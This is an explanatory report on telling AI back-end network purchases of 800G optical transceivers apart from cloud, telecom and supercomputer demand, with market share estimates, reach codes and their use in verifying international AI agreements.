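# Telling AI Back-End Networks from Cloud, Telecom and Supercomputer Demand for 800G Optics

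## The networks that buy 800G optics, and why an inspector would tell them apart

An optical transceiver is a pluggable module, about as long as a finger, that turns electrical signals into light and back. Data centers use transceivers to connect switches and servers over glass fiber. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Much of the demand for 800G modules comes from clusters of AI accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. Cloud companies, telecom carriers and scientific computing centers also buy them.

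That overlap makes it hard to find undeclared AI computing capacity through purchase records. Two thousand 800G modules on an invoice might be for a hidden AI cluster or for a cloud company replacing older links between its switches, and the analyst has to judge which.

An AI back-end network joins accelerators in different servers or racks. Clusters used only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, have one too. *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, an article in the optical-industry trade magazine Lightwave, defines these networks as infrastructure for both training and inference. An order that was plainly for a back-end network is therefore evidence of an AI cluster, but it doesn't show whether anyone trains a model there.

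### Modules, lanes and switches

Copper cable is cheaper than fiber, but at these speeds a plain copper cable works over only two or three meters. Longer links use fiber with a transceiver at each end. In the transceiver, a signal processor cleans up the electrical signal, and a laser and modulator send it through the fiber as changes in light. A photodetector at the far end converts the light back into an electrical signal.

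An 800G module sends data in parallel streams called lanes, using eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second or, in newer designs, four of 200. Operators can split many eight-lane modules into two 400G links, so one 800G module in a switch may connect to two 400G modules in servers. Lane speed also indicates the generation of the equipment. According to Lightwave, the shift to 200-gigabit lanes is the main reason for the industry's move from 800G to 1.6-terabit optics. In the second quarter of 2026, 800G switches still dominated shipments to AI back-end networks, while suppliers were starting to ship samples of 1.6-terabit switches.

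A switch connects these links. It reads the destination address on each packet of data that arrives at one port and sends the packet out through another. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes a typical data center as having a switch in each rack that connects the rack's servers to each other and to the internet. Large networks join the racks through one or two more layers of switches, and the links between layers use many transceivers.

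### One training step and one web request

These networks differ mostly in the traffic they carry. In a simplified training job, each of several hundred servers has eight accelerators and holds one full copy of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A single training step runs roughly as follows.

1. Each server fetches its share of the training examples from storage. This traffic crosses the front-end network, the general network that joins servers to storage, users and the rest of the data center.
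2. The eight accelerators in a server each hold a slice of every layer of the model. They compute partial results and swap them, layer after layer, over the scale-up network, a very fast and very short network that lets a small group of accelerators work almost as one. In many systems it covers a server or a rack and runs largely over copper.
3. Working backward through the layers, the accelerators calculate a gradient for each parameter, a number that tells the software which way to adjust it and by how much.
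4. Every server has seen different examples and so has different gradients. The servers average them over the back-end network.
5. Each server adjusts its copy of the model, and the next step begins. Every so often the job saves a snapshot of the model to storage, again over the front-end network.

AI clusters buy so much bandwidth because of this averaging. At two bytes per gradient, 70 billion gradients come to 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes for each of a server's eight accelerators. In ring all-reduce, a common method, each of N participants sends 2(N−1)/N times its own data, which for several hundred servers is close to 35 gigabytes per accelerator. Sending that much at every training step takes about a third of a second over an 800G link, which moves 100 gigabytes per second, and nearly three seconds over a 100G link. Engineers hide part of the delay by starting to send gradients before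 the calculation has finished, but they cannot hide all of it on a slow network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper on verification hardware, treats high-bandwidth interconnection as essential for frontier training with current techniques.

The servers also all send at about the same moment, and none can start the next step until the slowest transfer has arrived, so one bad link can leave thousands of chips idle.

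By contrast, a web request travels from a user's browser over the front-end network to a web server, which queries a cache, a few databases and perhaps a recommendation service, then assembles the page and sends it back. Most of the messages are small, kilobytes or a few megabytes. Requests from different users are independent, so their peaks tend to average out, and a late packet delays only one person's page. Operators can therefore let many servers share a lower-capacity uplink, which saves switches and optics.

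The front-end network still needs fast modules because the links in its upper layers carry the combined traffic of thousands of servers. Much of that traffic runs between servers inside the building, so the industry's labels, "north-south" for front-end traffic and "east-west" for back-end traffic, are only a rough guide. Front-end demand is also substantial. Lightwave reports that, by the market researcher Dell'Oro Group's count, switch sales for AI back-end networks did not exceed those for front-end networks until the second quarter of 2026.

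Answering a chatbot question can use both the front-end and back-end networks. The question arrives over the front end, like any web request. If the model fits within one server or rack, the scale-up network handles the traffic between accelerators. But operators often spread large models over more machines, or have one group of accelerators process the question and send intermediate results to another group that generates the answer. Both arrangements use the back-end network. Back-end modules therefore look the same whether a cluster is used for training or inference, and its internet traffic and data storage are better clues. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read data from local storage.

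### Longer links, carriers and supercomputers

Data-center interconnect (DCI) refers to the optical links between data-center buildings or sites. Cloud companies use it to copy data and shift work between sites. Some also use it to connect AI clusters at several sites so that they can share one job. This is called scale-across, and Lightwave counts it as part of the AI back end.

Telecom transport is the carriers' metropolitan and long-distance fiber network. It combines many customers' traffic, including home broadband, mobile and private business lines, and carries it over distances that need quite different optics from those used inside a building.

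A supercomputer network connects the processors of a machine used for scientific simulation, such as weather forecasting. Each processor simulates one region and, at every time step, exchanges values with the processors handling neighboring regions. This traffic resembles AI training traffic more than web traffic, so supercomputer buyers are hard to distinguish from AI cluster buyers.

### The search for undeclared sites

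Suppose several governments agree to declare their large AI clusters and accept limits on how they use them. Inspectors can visit a declared cluster and count the chips. It is much harder to show that there are no undeclared clusters, and purchase records might help with that.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) searched the history of nuclear inspection for methods that might work for AI treaties. To find undeclared data centers, Baker suggests using satellites and similar remote sensing, and monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run them. Challenge inspections, which can take place almost anywhere in a country, could then settle suspicions about a particular site.

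Intelligence agencies already watch nuclear-relevant trade in this way, and one of Baker's cases resembles the analyst's problem with optics. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral with many ordinary uses. Syria told international inspectors that the barite was for shielding radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its end use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the inspectors concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The purchase proved little by itself, but it became useful when inspectors could compare the stated purpose with the paperwork. Baker finds more generally that such sources often suggest a violation without establishing whether one occurred.

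In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on six layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programs. "Information from data center suppliers" is one of 15 supplementary mechanisms. They write that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, since such sites need many specialized components besides chips. But they class all 15 mechanisms as supplementary because each is either very limited in scope or open to evasion even when done well. They do see some value in forcing a violator to evade. For example, a state that hides a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and people there may talk. A buyer who routes switch orders through front companies also runs the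 risk that someone involved will talk.

Neither Baker's procurement suggestion nor the later entry on suppliers names optics or switches. Other proposals are just as general:

- Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would search customs data for a surge in imports of GPUs "or other critical components" far beyond what declared facilities need. They say that such a surge would indicate non-compliance. For GPUs the inference is reasonable. For 800G optics it fails unless the analyst can first take out the cloud, telecom and scientific buyers.
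- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that financial intelligence could follow purchases of chips, raw materials and "other data center components", and they think states could set this up in less than a year.

In this literature, network equipment appears mainly as a way to control or observe clusters that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, propose keeping fast links within a group of 128 chips and throttling the group's links to everything else. The group could then send out a model's answers but could not swap gradients with other groups fast enough to share a large training run. Their inference cluster keeps its fast internal network, which is one more reason not to read "back-end" as "training". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper on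 recording cluster traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

Data centers of all kinds can buy 800G optics, which is a sensible reason to neglect them. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar objection to tracking data centers. They argue for tracking AI chips instead, because the chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate and only a few companies can make them. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to work other than AI, so monitoring data centers in general would mostly cover irrelevant sites.

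Optics are still worth looking at because chip tracking has gaps. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals by the problem each one addresses. They found that the proposals focus on keeping known facilities under control, and less on stopping uncontrolled purchases or detecting hidden capacity. Their list of detection measures includes satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers. It has no category for network equipment, though they mention sales records as a source.

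They also report, using data from the research group Epoch AI, that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but they estimate that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Satellites reliably pick out sites that draw as much power as about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's, and a cluster a hundredth that size fits in a shipping container.

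A cluster of any of these sizes needs a network, so a verifier who missed the chip purchases might still detect the cluster through its network purchases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers. If supply is similarly concentrated elsewhere, a verifier would have few sellers to ask, though those sellers might not cooperate.

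### What the analyst may hold

Investigators already trace AI chips through purchase records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought in about six months, some of them through multimillion-dollar contracts that also covered many other items. It also used trade data to identify 50 export shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is based on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records.

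An optics analyst would have similar papers, which differ a good deal in what they reveal. The useful features are a module's range, its physical shape, the switches that go with it, and the timing and size of the order.

| Record | Distance and shape | Switches | Timing | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with part numbers | Both, from the part number | Exact model, and so the number of ports | Date of sale, sometimes of delivery | The final user, if a reseller is the buyer |
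| Tender | Only if the buyer specifies them | Often a minimum speed or port count | Planned delivery date | What the winning supplier actually delivered |
| Shipment total | Neither, as a rule | Often in one category with transceivers | Month or quarter | Speed, model and mix of products |

The invoice is by far the best of these. It lists each module's product name, which commonly includes the speed, the shape and a short code for the distance class, and the maker's data sheet gives the rest. It also lists quantities, so the analyst can compare the number of modules with the number of switches.

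A tender is published before the equipment arrives, and although it is less specific about parts, it can be more explicit about purpose. It may name the institution, the building and the servers that the network will connect. If those servers include accelerators, an inspector hardly needs to infer the network's purpose from the optics.

Shipment totals are the weakest evidence. Transceivers usually ship under the six-digit customs code 8517.62, which also covers switches and home routers, so an inspector cannot tell from a total under that code whether the goods were optical. A manufacturer's own 800G shipment figures are more specific, but they normally combine many customers.

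A buyer who wants to hide purchases can make any of these records unreliable. Wasil and colleagues mention shell companies as a way around financial monitoring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper on evasion, compares undisclosed purchases of computing equipment to splitting a bank transaction into amounts too small to report, and suggests auditing suspected organizations. Honest records can also be incomplete. C4ADS counted only the chips that documents mentioned explicitly, and expects the true number to be higher. Optics are probably undercounted more than chips, since a contract that names its GPUs may cover the whole network in a single line.

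## How much each kind of buyer takes

Of the 800G modules sold worldwide in 2026, probably 70 to 80 percent go into AI back-end networks, and most of the rest go into front-end networks. Coherent modules, which interconnect and telecom buyers use for long distances, make up about 0.5 percent. Scientific supercomputers probably take less than 1 percent. These shares are estimates because the published market figures don't break down 800G modules by the type of network they end up in. An analyst can use them as a starting point before looking at the features of an order.

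Two market research firms supply most of the evidence. Dell'Oro Group counts switches and sorts them by network, while Cignal AI counts optical modules and sorts them by type.

### Back-end and front-end switches

AI back-end networks overtook front-end networks in switch sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group. This happened within three years of their emergence as a market, sooner than the firm had expected. In July 2024 it still forecast that front-end networks would bring in most Ethernet switch sales for the next few years, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Front end networks to generate $100 billion in sales*. Front-end networks still brought in well over half in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Switch Market Doubled in Three Years, Hits Record 3Q 2025* (2025).

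The crossover is a poor base rate for 800G optics because it compares spending on switches of every speed. It also seems to include InfiniBand, which competes with Ethernet in AI clusters and supercomputers. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) put Ethernet at about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter. If that share was similar in the second quarter, front-end networks may still have led in Ethernet switch sales.

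A forecast of ports is more useful. Carroll (2025), in *Dell'Oro*, an article for the trade publication Converge Digest, gives the firm's forecast from July 2025: front-end networks would take nearly 90 million switch ports at 800G and 1.6T over five years, and back-end shipments would exceed that "by more than three times". If this means more than 270 million back-end ports, the front-end share is at most

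90 / (90 + 270) = 25 percent.

The forecast gives a minimum for back-end networks, so it implies a front-end share of under a quarter. If "exceed by" is read more strictly, back-end networks would take more than four times as many ports as front-end networks, and the front-end share would be under a fifth.

The 2025 sales figures allow a rough check. In the third quarter, 100G, 200G and 400G equipment made up more than two-thirds of front-end switch sales, and Dell'Oro Group said that most 800G shipments went to back-end networks. If front-end networks had 60 percent of all Ethernet sales, their 800G purchases were less than 20 percent of the total. If nearly all of the back end's 40 percent was for 800G, the front end had less than a third of 800G sales. Back-end sales have since grown faster than front-end sales, so a front-end share of 20 to 30 percent in 2026 looks reasonable.

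Dell'Oro Group revised its front-end forecast in August 2026. The summary in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* has no updated port count, but it says AI will drive more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years. Both sides of the 2025 ratio have therefore probably risen.

Back-end Ethernet switch sales more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, presumably from a year earlier, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). Part of that growth came from scale-up switches, which entered volume production during the quarter. Scale-up links run largely over copper, so back-end switch sales may now grow faster than back-end optics purchases.

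### Coherent modules

Coherent modules encode data in the phase and amplitude of light, which lets a signal travel tens to thousands of kilometers. The modules that connect equipment inside a building are simpler and encode data in brightness alone. Cignal AI classifies the simpler modules as "datacom" and coherent modules as "telecom".

In July 2025 Cignal AI (2025) forecast shipments of just over 200,000 coherent 800G modules in 2026. To turn that into a share, an analyst needs the total for ordinary 800G modules, which can be estimated in two ways:

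- From annual shipments: Cignal AI (2026) counted more than 42 million datacom modules of 400G and faster in 2025, split between 400G and 800G. An even split would mean about 21 million at 800G. The firm expects 800G shipments to more than double in 2026, which gives more than 42 million.
- From one quarter: Cignal AI (2026) reported in June that almost 20 million such modules had shipped in the first quarter of 2026, and that 800G now accounted for the majority. That is around 10 million 800G modules or more in three months, or at least 40 million over a year at the same pace.

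The two estimates agree well, though they rest on the same firm's data. With 40 million as the total, the coherent share is

200,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.5 percent.

Demand for coherent modules may exceed the forecast. In June, Cignal AI expected the longer-range version, 800ZR+, to reach its 2026 forecast easily, and its later *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* describes coherent 800G modules as heading toward millions of units. But even a million units in 2026 would be only about 2.4 percent of all 800G modules.

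That half a percent includes more cloud companies than carriers. Coherent modules increasingly plug straight into routers and switches, replacing separate transmission equipment. Cignal AI expects cloud operators to account for more than 80 percent of such deployments, and in its forecast it names Meta as the first customer for 800ZR+. A coherent module therefore indicates a long link, but the buyer may well be an AI company.

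The half-percent figure also leaves out some interconnect and telecom demand. Carriers' equipment rooms and links between neighboring buildings can use ordinary modules, which Cignal AI's datacom total would include.

### The table of buyers

The supercomputer share is the hardest to determine. Dell'Oro Group divides back-end customers into the large American and Chinese cloud companies, AI model builders, "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI accelerators) and large enterprises, with no separate line for scientific computing. Counts of Ethernet equipment also miss many supercomputers. Morgan (2026) notes in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that many supercomputing laboratories still prefer InfiniBand.

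As a rough upper limit, supercomputers would need 200,000 of the 800G modules a year. This assumes ten large machines a year, each using 20,000 modules, which is probably generous. The total is about the same as the forecast for coherent modules, and is also half a percent of the market.

| Buyer | Best recent figure | Quantity measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI back-end | More than 270 million over five years | Switch ports at 800G and 1.6T, 2025 forecast | Dell'Oro Group, in Carroll |
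| AI back-end | Larger than front-end in 2Q 2026 | Switch revenue at all speeds | Dell'Oro Group |
| Front-end | Nearly 90 million over five years | Switch ports at 800G and 1.6T, 2025 forecast | Dell'Oro Group, in Carroll |
| Back-end and front-end together | More than 40 million in 2026 | Ordinary 800G modules | Estimate from Cignal AI |
| Interconnect and telecom | Just over 200,000 in 2026 | Coherent 800G modules, 2025 forecast | Cignal AI |
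| Interconnect and telecom | $2.0 billion in 1Q 2026 | Revenue from telecom optical components at all speeds | Cignal AI |
| Supercomputers | Perhaps 200,000 a year at most | 800G modules | Assumed machine sizes, as above |

### Dollars, ports and categories

For the two interconnect and telecom rows, the share depends heavily on whether it is measured in revenue or in modules. In the first quarter of 2026, datacom components brought in $7.7 billion and telecom components $2.0 billion, about a fifth of the total. That fifth is far too high an estimate of the chance that an 800G module was for a long-distance link, because the telecom figure covers other speeds and many parts besides pluggable modules, and coherent modules cost much more than ordinary ones. If a coherent module cost ten times as much, 200,000 of them would make up about 5 percent of spending on 800G modules but only 0.5 percent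 of the units.

The same problem is worse for complete systems. Carroll's publication gives Dell'Oro Group's total for optical transport equipment as $16 billion in 2025, with forecast growth of 16 percent to about $18.6 billion in 2026. Much of that money goes on chassis, amplifiers and other equipment besides modules.

Price changes can also make revenue rise much faster than the number of links. Morgan, citing figures from the research firm IDC, reports that sales of data-center Ethernet switches rose 61 percent to just over $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Morgan thinks more expensive components account for a good part of the increase in Ethernet revenue. In optics, Cignal AI says component shortages are slowing the usual fall in prices.

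Counting switch ports avoids the price problem but doesn't give the number of modules, because some ports stay empty and others take copper cable. A fiber link between two switches uses two switch ports and two modules, while one between a switch and a server uses one switch port and two modules, one of them in the server. Where operators split an 800G port into two 400G links, an 800G count also leaves out the 400G modules in the servers.

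Module shipments can greatly exceed port shipments, as the figures for 1.6T equipment show. Cignal AI expects more than 10 million 1.6T modules to ship in 2026, an average of about 2.5 million a quarter. But shipments of 1.6T ports on back-end Ethernet switches had only just passed one million in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). InfiniBand probably accounts for part of the gap, since some of its switches use 1.6T modules to carry pairs of 800G ports. Modules at the server end or bought ahead of the switches could account for more of it.

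Analysts also define their categories differently. Suppose Meta connects two AI clusters in different cities with 800ZR+ modules that plug into its switches. Cignal AI would count the modules as telecom, while Dell'Oro Group would count the switches as AI back-end, because its back-end category includes scale-across networks. Dell'Oro Group would count the links that bring training data to the same clusters as front-end, even though an AI company bought them for AI servers.

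"AI optics" is an even looser category. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) values "AI-focused" transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in 2026. It is safer to calculate AI's share using only figures from the same firm and the same report, because each firm decides separately what to count. TrendForce's discussion of AI demand, for instance, includes coherent modules for interconnect, which Cignal AI leaves out of datacom. Dividing TrendForce's 2025 figure by Cignal AI's datacom revenue for that year, just over $19 billion, yields about 87 percent, but this is not a real market share. Nor is the 67 percent that results from dividing TrendForce's 2026 figure by the $39 billion that IEEE ComSoc gives for projected demand for optical transceivers and hardware.

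### The move from 800G to 1.6T

The AI share of 800G purchases will probably fall, because the newest AI clusters are moving to 1.6T. Modules at that speed began shipping in volume only at the end of 2025, but if Cignal AI's forecasts for 2026 are right, 1.6T already accounts for about a fifth of all 800G and 1.6T modules. *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics* (Nowell and Roberts, 2026), a presentation by two Cisco engineers, includes a Dell'Oro Group forecast in which most back-end switch ports run at 1.6T in 2027. The engineers expect the rest of the market to adopt the faster equipment later, once the largest cloud companies have brought costs down.

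This affects the port forecast above, which combined the two speeds. Suppose that over the five years two-thirds of back-end ports run at 1.6T, but only one-third of front-end ports do. That leaves 90 million back-end and 60 million front-end ports at 800G, so the front-end share is 40 percent instead of 25. These fractions are invented, but the front-end share of 800G ports will probably rise as back-end networks move to 1.6T faster, making an 800G order in 2028 weaker evidence of an AI cluster than the same order in 2026.

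The change from 800G to 1.6T should be gradual. Cignal AI does not expect demand for 800G modules to slow through 2027. Nowell and Roberts also think that AI networks will often split a 1.6T port into two 800G connections, so a cluster with 1.6T modules in its switches may still need 800G modules in its servers. An inspector should search for both speeds, because a search for 800G alone would find half of that purchase and could badly underestimate the network.

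### From the world market to one order

All of these shares count modules, but an analyst has to judge orders. Because AI clusters are few and large, their share of orders can be much smaller than their share of modules. Suppose that ten AI clusters each order 30,000 modules and 100 other buyers each order 1,000. AI accounts for 300,000 of the 400,000 modules, or 75 percent, but only 10 of the 110 orders, or 9 percent. An analyst who assumed that an order picked at random had a 75 percent chance of being for AI would greatly overestimate the chance.

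The world total also reflects a handful of buyers, most of them American. In the third quarter of 2026, the market for optical transport equipment grew 24 percent, while suppliers' revenue from North American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, grew 75 percent, according to ServerNews' *Dell'Oro Group* (2026). A country with no hyperscaler may have a completely different mix. If its main buyers in a given year are a carrier and a bank, the AI share could be close to zero. Cignal AI notes that the Chinese market has its own requirements, which influence the choice of technology.

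The type of company doesn't settle what its 800G optics are for, either. Deutsche Telekom is a carrier, but its 800G purchases may not all be for telecom transport. In February 2026 it opened an AI data center in Germany with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and it has already sold their capacity. IEEE ComSoc reports that the company is considering another 20,000. For a buyer like this, recent projects are a much better starting point than any market average.

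A verifier is looking for undeclared clusters, but most AI purchases may be for declared ones. Suppose a country buys 100,000 modules in a year, 75,000 of them for AI back-end networks, and inspectors match 70,000 of those to declared clusters. Of the remaining 30,000 modules, 5,000, or about 17 percent, are for undeclared AI clusters. If the inspectors can then trace 20,000 of the other 25,000 to known cloud and carrier projects, undeclared clusters account for half of the 10,000 modules left.

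## Link reach: setting aside data-center interconnect and telecom transport

An analyst can first sort modules of unknown use by reach, or distance class, because most makers include it in the product name. Coherent modules are for links between sites, while simpler direct-detect modules are mostly for links within a building or campus. An analyst can no longer safely set aside nearly every coherent order as interconnect or telecom, as was possible a few years ago, because companies now use coherent modules to join AI clusters at different sites. Reach is also little help in separating AI back-end networks from front-end networks, since both use the same short-range modules.

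### Reading a reach code

| Code | Longest link | Fiber | Optical method | Power | Rough price | Usual buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR8 | 50–100 m | Multimode, 8 pairs | Direct-detect | About 15 W | Hundreds of dollars | AI clusters, especially older ones |
| DR8 | 500 m | Single-mode, 8 pairs | Direct-detect | About 15 W | Hundreds of dollars | AI back-end and front-end networks |
| 2xFR4 | 2 km | Single-mode, 2 pairs | Direct-detect | 15–18 W | Hundreds of dollars | The same, often for links between halls |
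| 2xLR4 | 10 km | Single-mode, 2 pairs | Direct-detect | 15–18 W | Around $1,000 | Campuses and carriers' equipment rooms |
| ZR | About 120 km | Single-mode, one shared pair | Coherent | Under 28 W | Several thousand dollars | Cloud companies, within a metropolitan area |
| ZR+ | About 1,000 km | Single-mode, one shared pair | Coherent | Under 30 W | Several thousand dollars | Cloud companies and carriers, between cities |

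The power limits for ZR and ZR+ are Nowell and Roberts's figures for Cisco's modules, and the short-range figures are typical values. Prices are order-of-magnitude estimates because the largest buyers negotiate their own. As a check, dividing Cignal AI's datacom revenue for the first quarter of 2026 by its count of modules gives roughly $400 a module. The ZR+ distance depends on speed. Converge Digest reports that a new Marvell module can carry 800G for up to 1,000 kilometers, or 400G for up to 3,000.

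Multimode fiber has a wide core, which works with cheap lasers but lets light take several paths of slightly different lengths. At these speeds, that blurs the signal within about 100 meters. Single-mode fiber has a much narrower core that allows only one path. DR8 modules use a separate pair of fibers for each of their eight lanes, while FR4 and LR4 modules use less fiber by sending four lanes down one strand in different colors.

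Makers don't all use the same names. Nvidia's *Transceivers and Fiber Details* lists SR8 as 2xSR4 and DR8 as 2xDR4, because each module has two 400G ports. Cisco's short multimode version ends in VR8. In AddOn Networks' catalogue, *Industry Standard 800GBase Transceivers*, the QDD-800GB-DR8-AO reaches 500 meters and the QDD-800GB-DR8P-AO reaches 2 kilometers. Cisco also sells a module ending in DR8P, but the P may mean something else there, because Cisco has a separate module ending in DR8-2. Some product names have no reach code. An analyst who finds "MMS4X00-NM-HGX" on an invoice needs Nvidia's data sheet, *MMS4X00-NM-HGX 800Gbps Twin-port OSFP*, to learn that it is a 500-meter 2xDR4 module.

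The code also gives only the maximum distance. According to Juniper, its OSFP-800G-DR4-2 module can run in either a 2-kilometer or a 500-meter mode, and an operator can use it on a 30-meter link.

### Why coherent modules go farther and cost more

Light weakens as it travels through fiber, and its pulses spread into one another. At the wavelengths that coherent modules use, only about 1 percent of the light is left after 100 kilometers. Amplifiers can restore the lost power but can't undo the spreading, which happens because a signal contains a narrow band of wavelengths that travel at slightly different speeds. At the signaling rate of an 800ZR module, a pulse would spread across nearly 200 neighbors in 100 kilometers.

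A direct-detect receiver measures the brightness of the light but, unlike a coherent receiver, loses its phase (the wave's position in its cycle). Without the phase, its processor can't reverse the spreading of the pulses, so the link works only while the pulses are still fairly distinct.

1. A tunable laser in the sending module produces light of one very precise color.
2. A modulator changes both the amplitude and the phase of the light, in each of two polarizations. Each polarization carries 4 bits per symbol, and the module sends 118 billion symbols per second. That comes to 118 × 4 × 2 = 944 gigabits per second, enough for 800G of data plus error correction.
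3. Amplifiers along the route make up for the lost light.
4. The receiving module mixes the incoming signal with light from its own laser. The two interfere, and the pattern reveals the phase as well as the amplitude.
5. A processor calculates what the pulses looked like before they spread, then corrects the remaining errors.

The precise laser, the more complicated modulator and receiver, and the much larger processor account for most of the extra cost and power.

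None of this helps in a hall of accelerators, where most links are shorter than 100 meters. If a coherent module costs $5,000 and a DR8 costs $500, using coherent optics in a back-end network with 20,000 modules would raise the bill from $10 million to $100 million. The coherent modules would also draw about 260 kilowatts more, nearly enough for two of the 140-kilowatt racks that Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes. For a cluster of that size, the extra power is minor, but the extra $90 million is significant. Heavier error correction would also delay every transfer. The order would take about a tenth of the coherent 800G modules that Cignal AI forecast worldwide for 2026.

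A buyer hiding a small cluster might accept the cost, because the difference for 2,000 modules is only $9 million. But a coherent module needs another one at the far end, and network adapters in servers generally can't power or cool a 30-watt module. The links to the servers would still use ordinary modules, which an inspector could look for.

Nowell and Roberts explain that coherent optics replace direct detection at shorter distances as speeds rise. They say the next Ethernet standard uses direct detection up to 10 kilometers and coherent optics from 10 to 40. They also group 800LR with the coherent 800ZR, so "LR" in a name doesn't guarantee direct detection. Marvell intends its new 1.6T coherent module partly for campus links of up to 20 kilometers. Those distances are still far longer than any data hall.

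### What else long-distance buyers order

A long link needs more than a module at each end, and the other equipment can be better evidence of who is building it.

The tunable laser matters because many modules share one fiber, each on its own wavelength. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes links that put 64 signals of 800G on one pair of fibers, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second. With tunable modules, an operator can set the wavelength at installation and keep one kind of spare for all 64. Product descriptions therefore often include "tunable" or the name of a wavelength range, either "C-band" or "L-band".

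The wavelengths must pass through a line system of multiplexers, which combine and separate them, and amplifiers, which boost them. Meta needs amplifier sites along the route once a link is longer than about 150 kilometers. Cloud companies increasingly buy the line system separately from the modules. IEEE ComSoc, citing Dell'Oro Group figures, reports that revenue from these "open" line systems rose nearly 90 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and that Ciena and Nokia together have more than 85 percent of the market. An inspector would have only two main suppliers to approach about amplified routes.

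Older networks use transponders, separate boxes that convert a router's ordinary signal into a coherent one. Meta's transponders drew up to 2 kilowatts for 4.8 to 6.4 terabits, or roughly 250 to 330 watts per 800G of capacity. A coherent module plugged directly into the router adds 10 to 15 watts. Cignal AI (2026) expects embedded optics, which are built into transport equipment, to be increasingly confined to undersea cables and the longest land routes.

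Transponders also make short-range modules harder to sort. Every connection between a router and a transponder needs an ordinary module at each end, so a carrier's order may include FR4 or LR4 modules used only within an equipment room. If the number of these modules matches the number of transponder ports, they are probably for those connections.

Long links also need routers or switches with deep packet buffers, the memory that holds data waiting for transmission. When a switch signals a sender to stop, data keeps arriving for one round trip. Light covers a kilometer of fiber in 5 microseconds, so the round trip on a 100-kilometer link takes 1 millisecond. An 800G link delivers 100 megabytes in that time, compared with 100 kilobytes during the round trip on a 100-meter link.

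Deep buffers were once a fairly good sign of a carrier. Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* still describes them as a telecom solution and argues that they suit AI badly because delays become unpredictable as the buffers fill and drain. Nvidia was promoting its own alternative, which it says achieved up to 1.9 times the bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet in a test over 10 kilometers. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), by contrast, reports that the company uses deep-buffer switches on the long links between its AI sites.

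Cloud operators made up 30 percent of spending on optical transport hardware at the end of 2025, according to Cignal AI (2026), far below their expected share of the coherent modules that plug into routers and switches. A transponder purchase is therefore more likely to come from a carrier than a purchase of coherent modules alone is.

### AI clusters that span several sites

Meta's plans for its AI clusters have outgrown its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped land next to them. The company looks for additional sites as close as possible because delay between machines slows a cluster down. It connects the sites with FR modules for links up to 3 kilometers, LR modules for links up to 10 kilometers, and 800G ZR technology with many wavelengths per fiber for anything longer. The standard reach of FR modules is 2 kilometers, but Meta extends it to 3 by assuming less signal loss in its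 fiber and connectors. The first ZR links are short enough to need no amplifier sites along the way.

Cignal AI expects Meta to lead adoption of 800ZR+. It attributes the entire increase in its July 2025 forecast to additional links between hyperscalers' data centers, citing feedback from industry sources and suppliers. Meta confirms that it uses 800G coherent technology for its AI sites and lists support for 800ZR+ among the advantages of its newer routers, but it gives no module counts.

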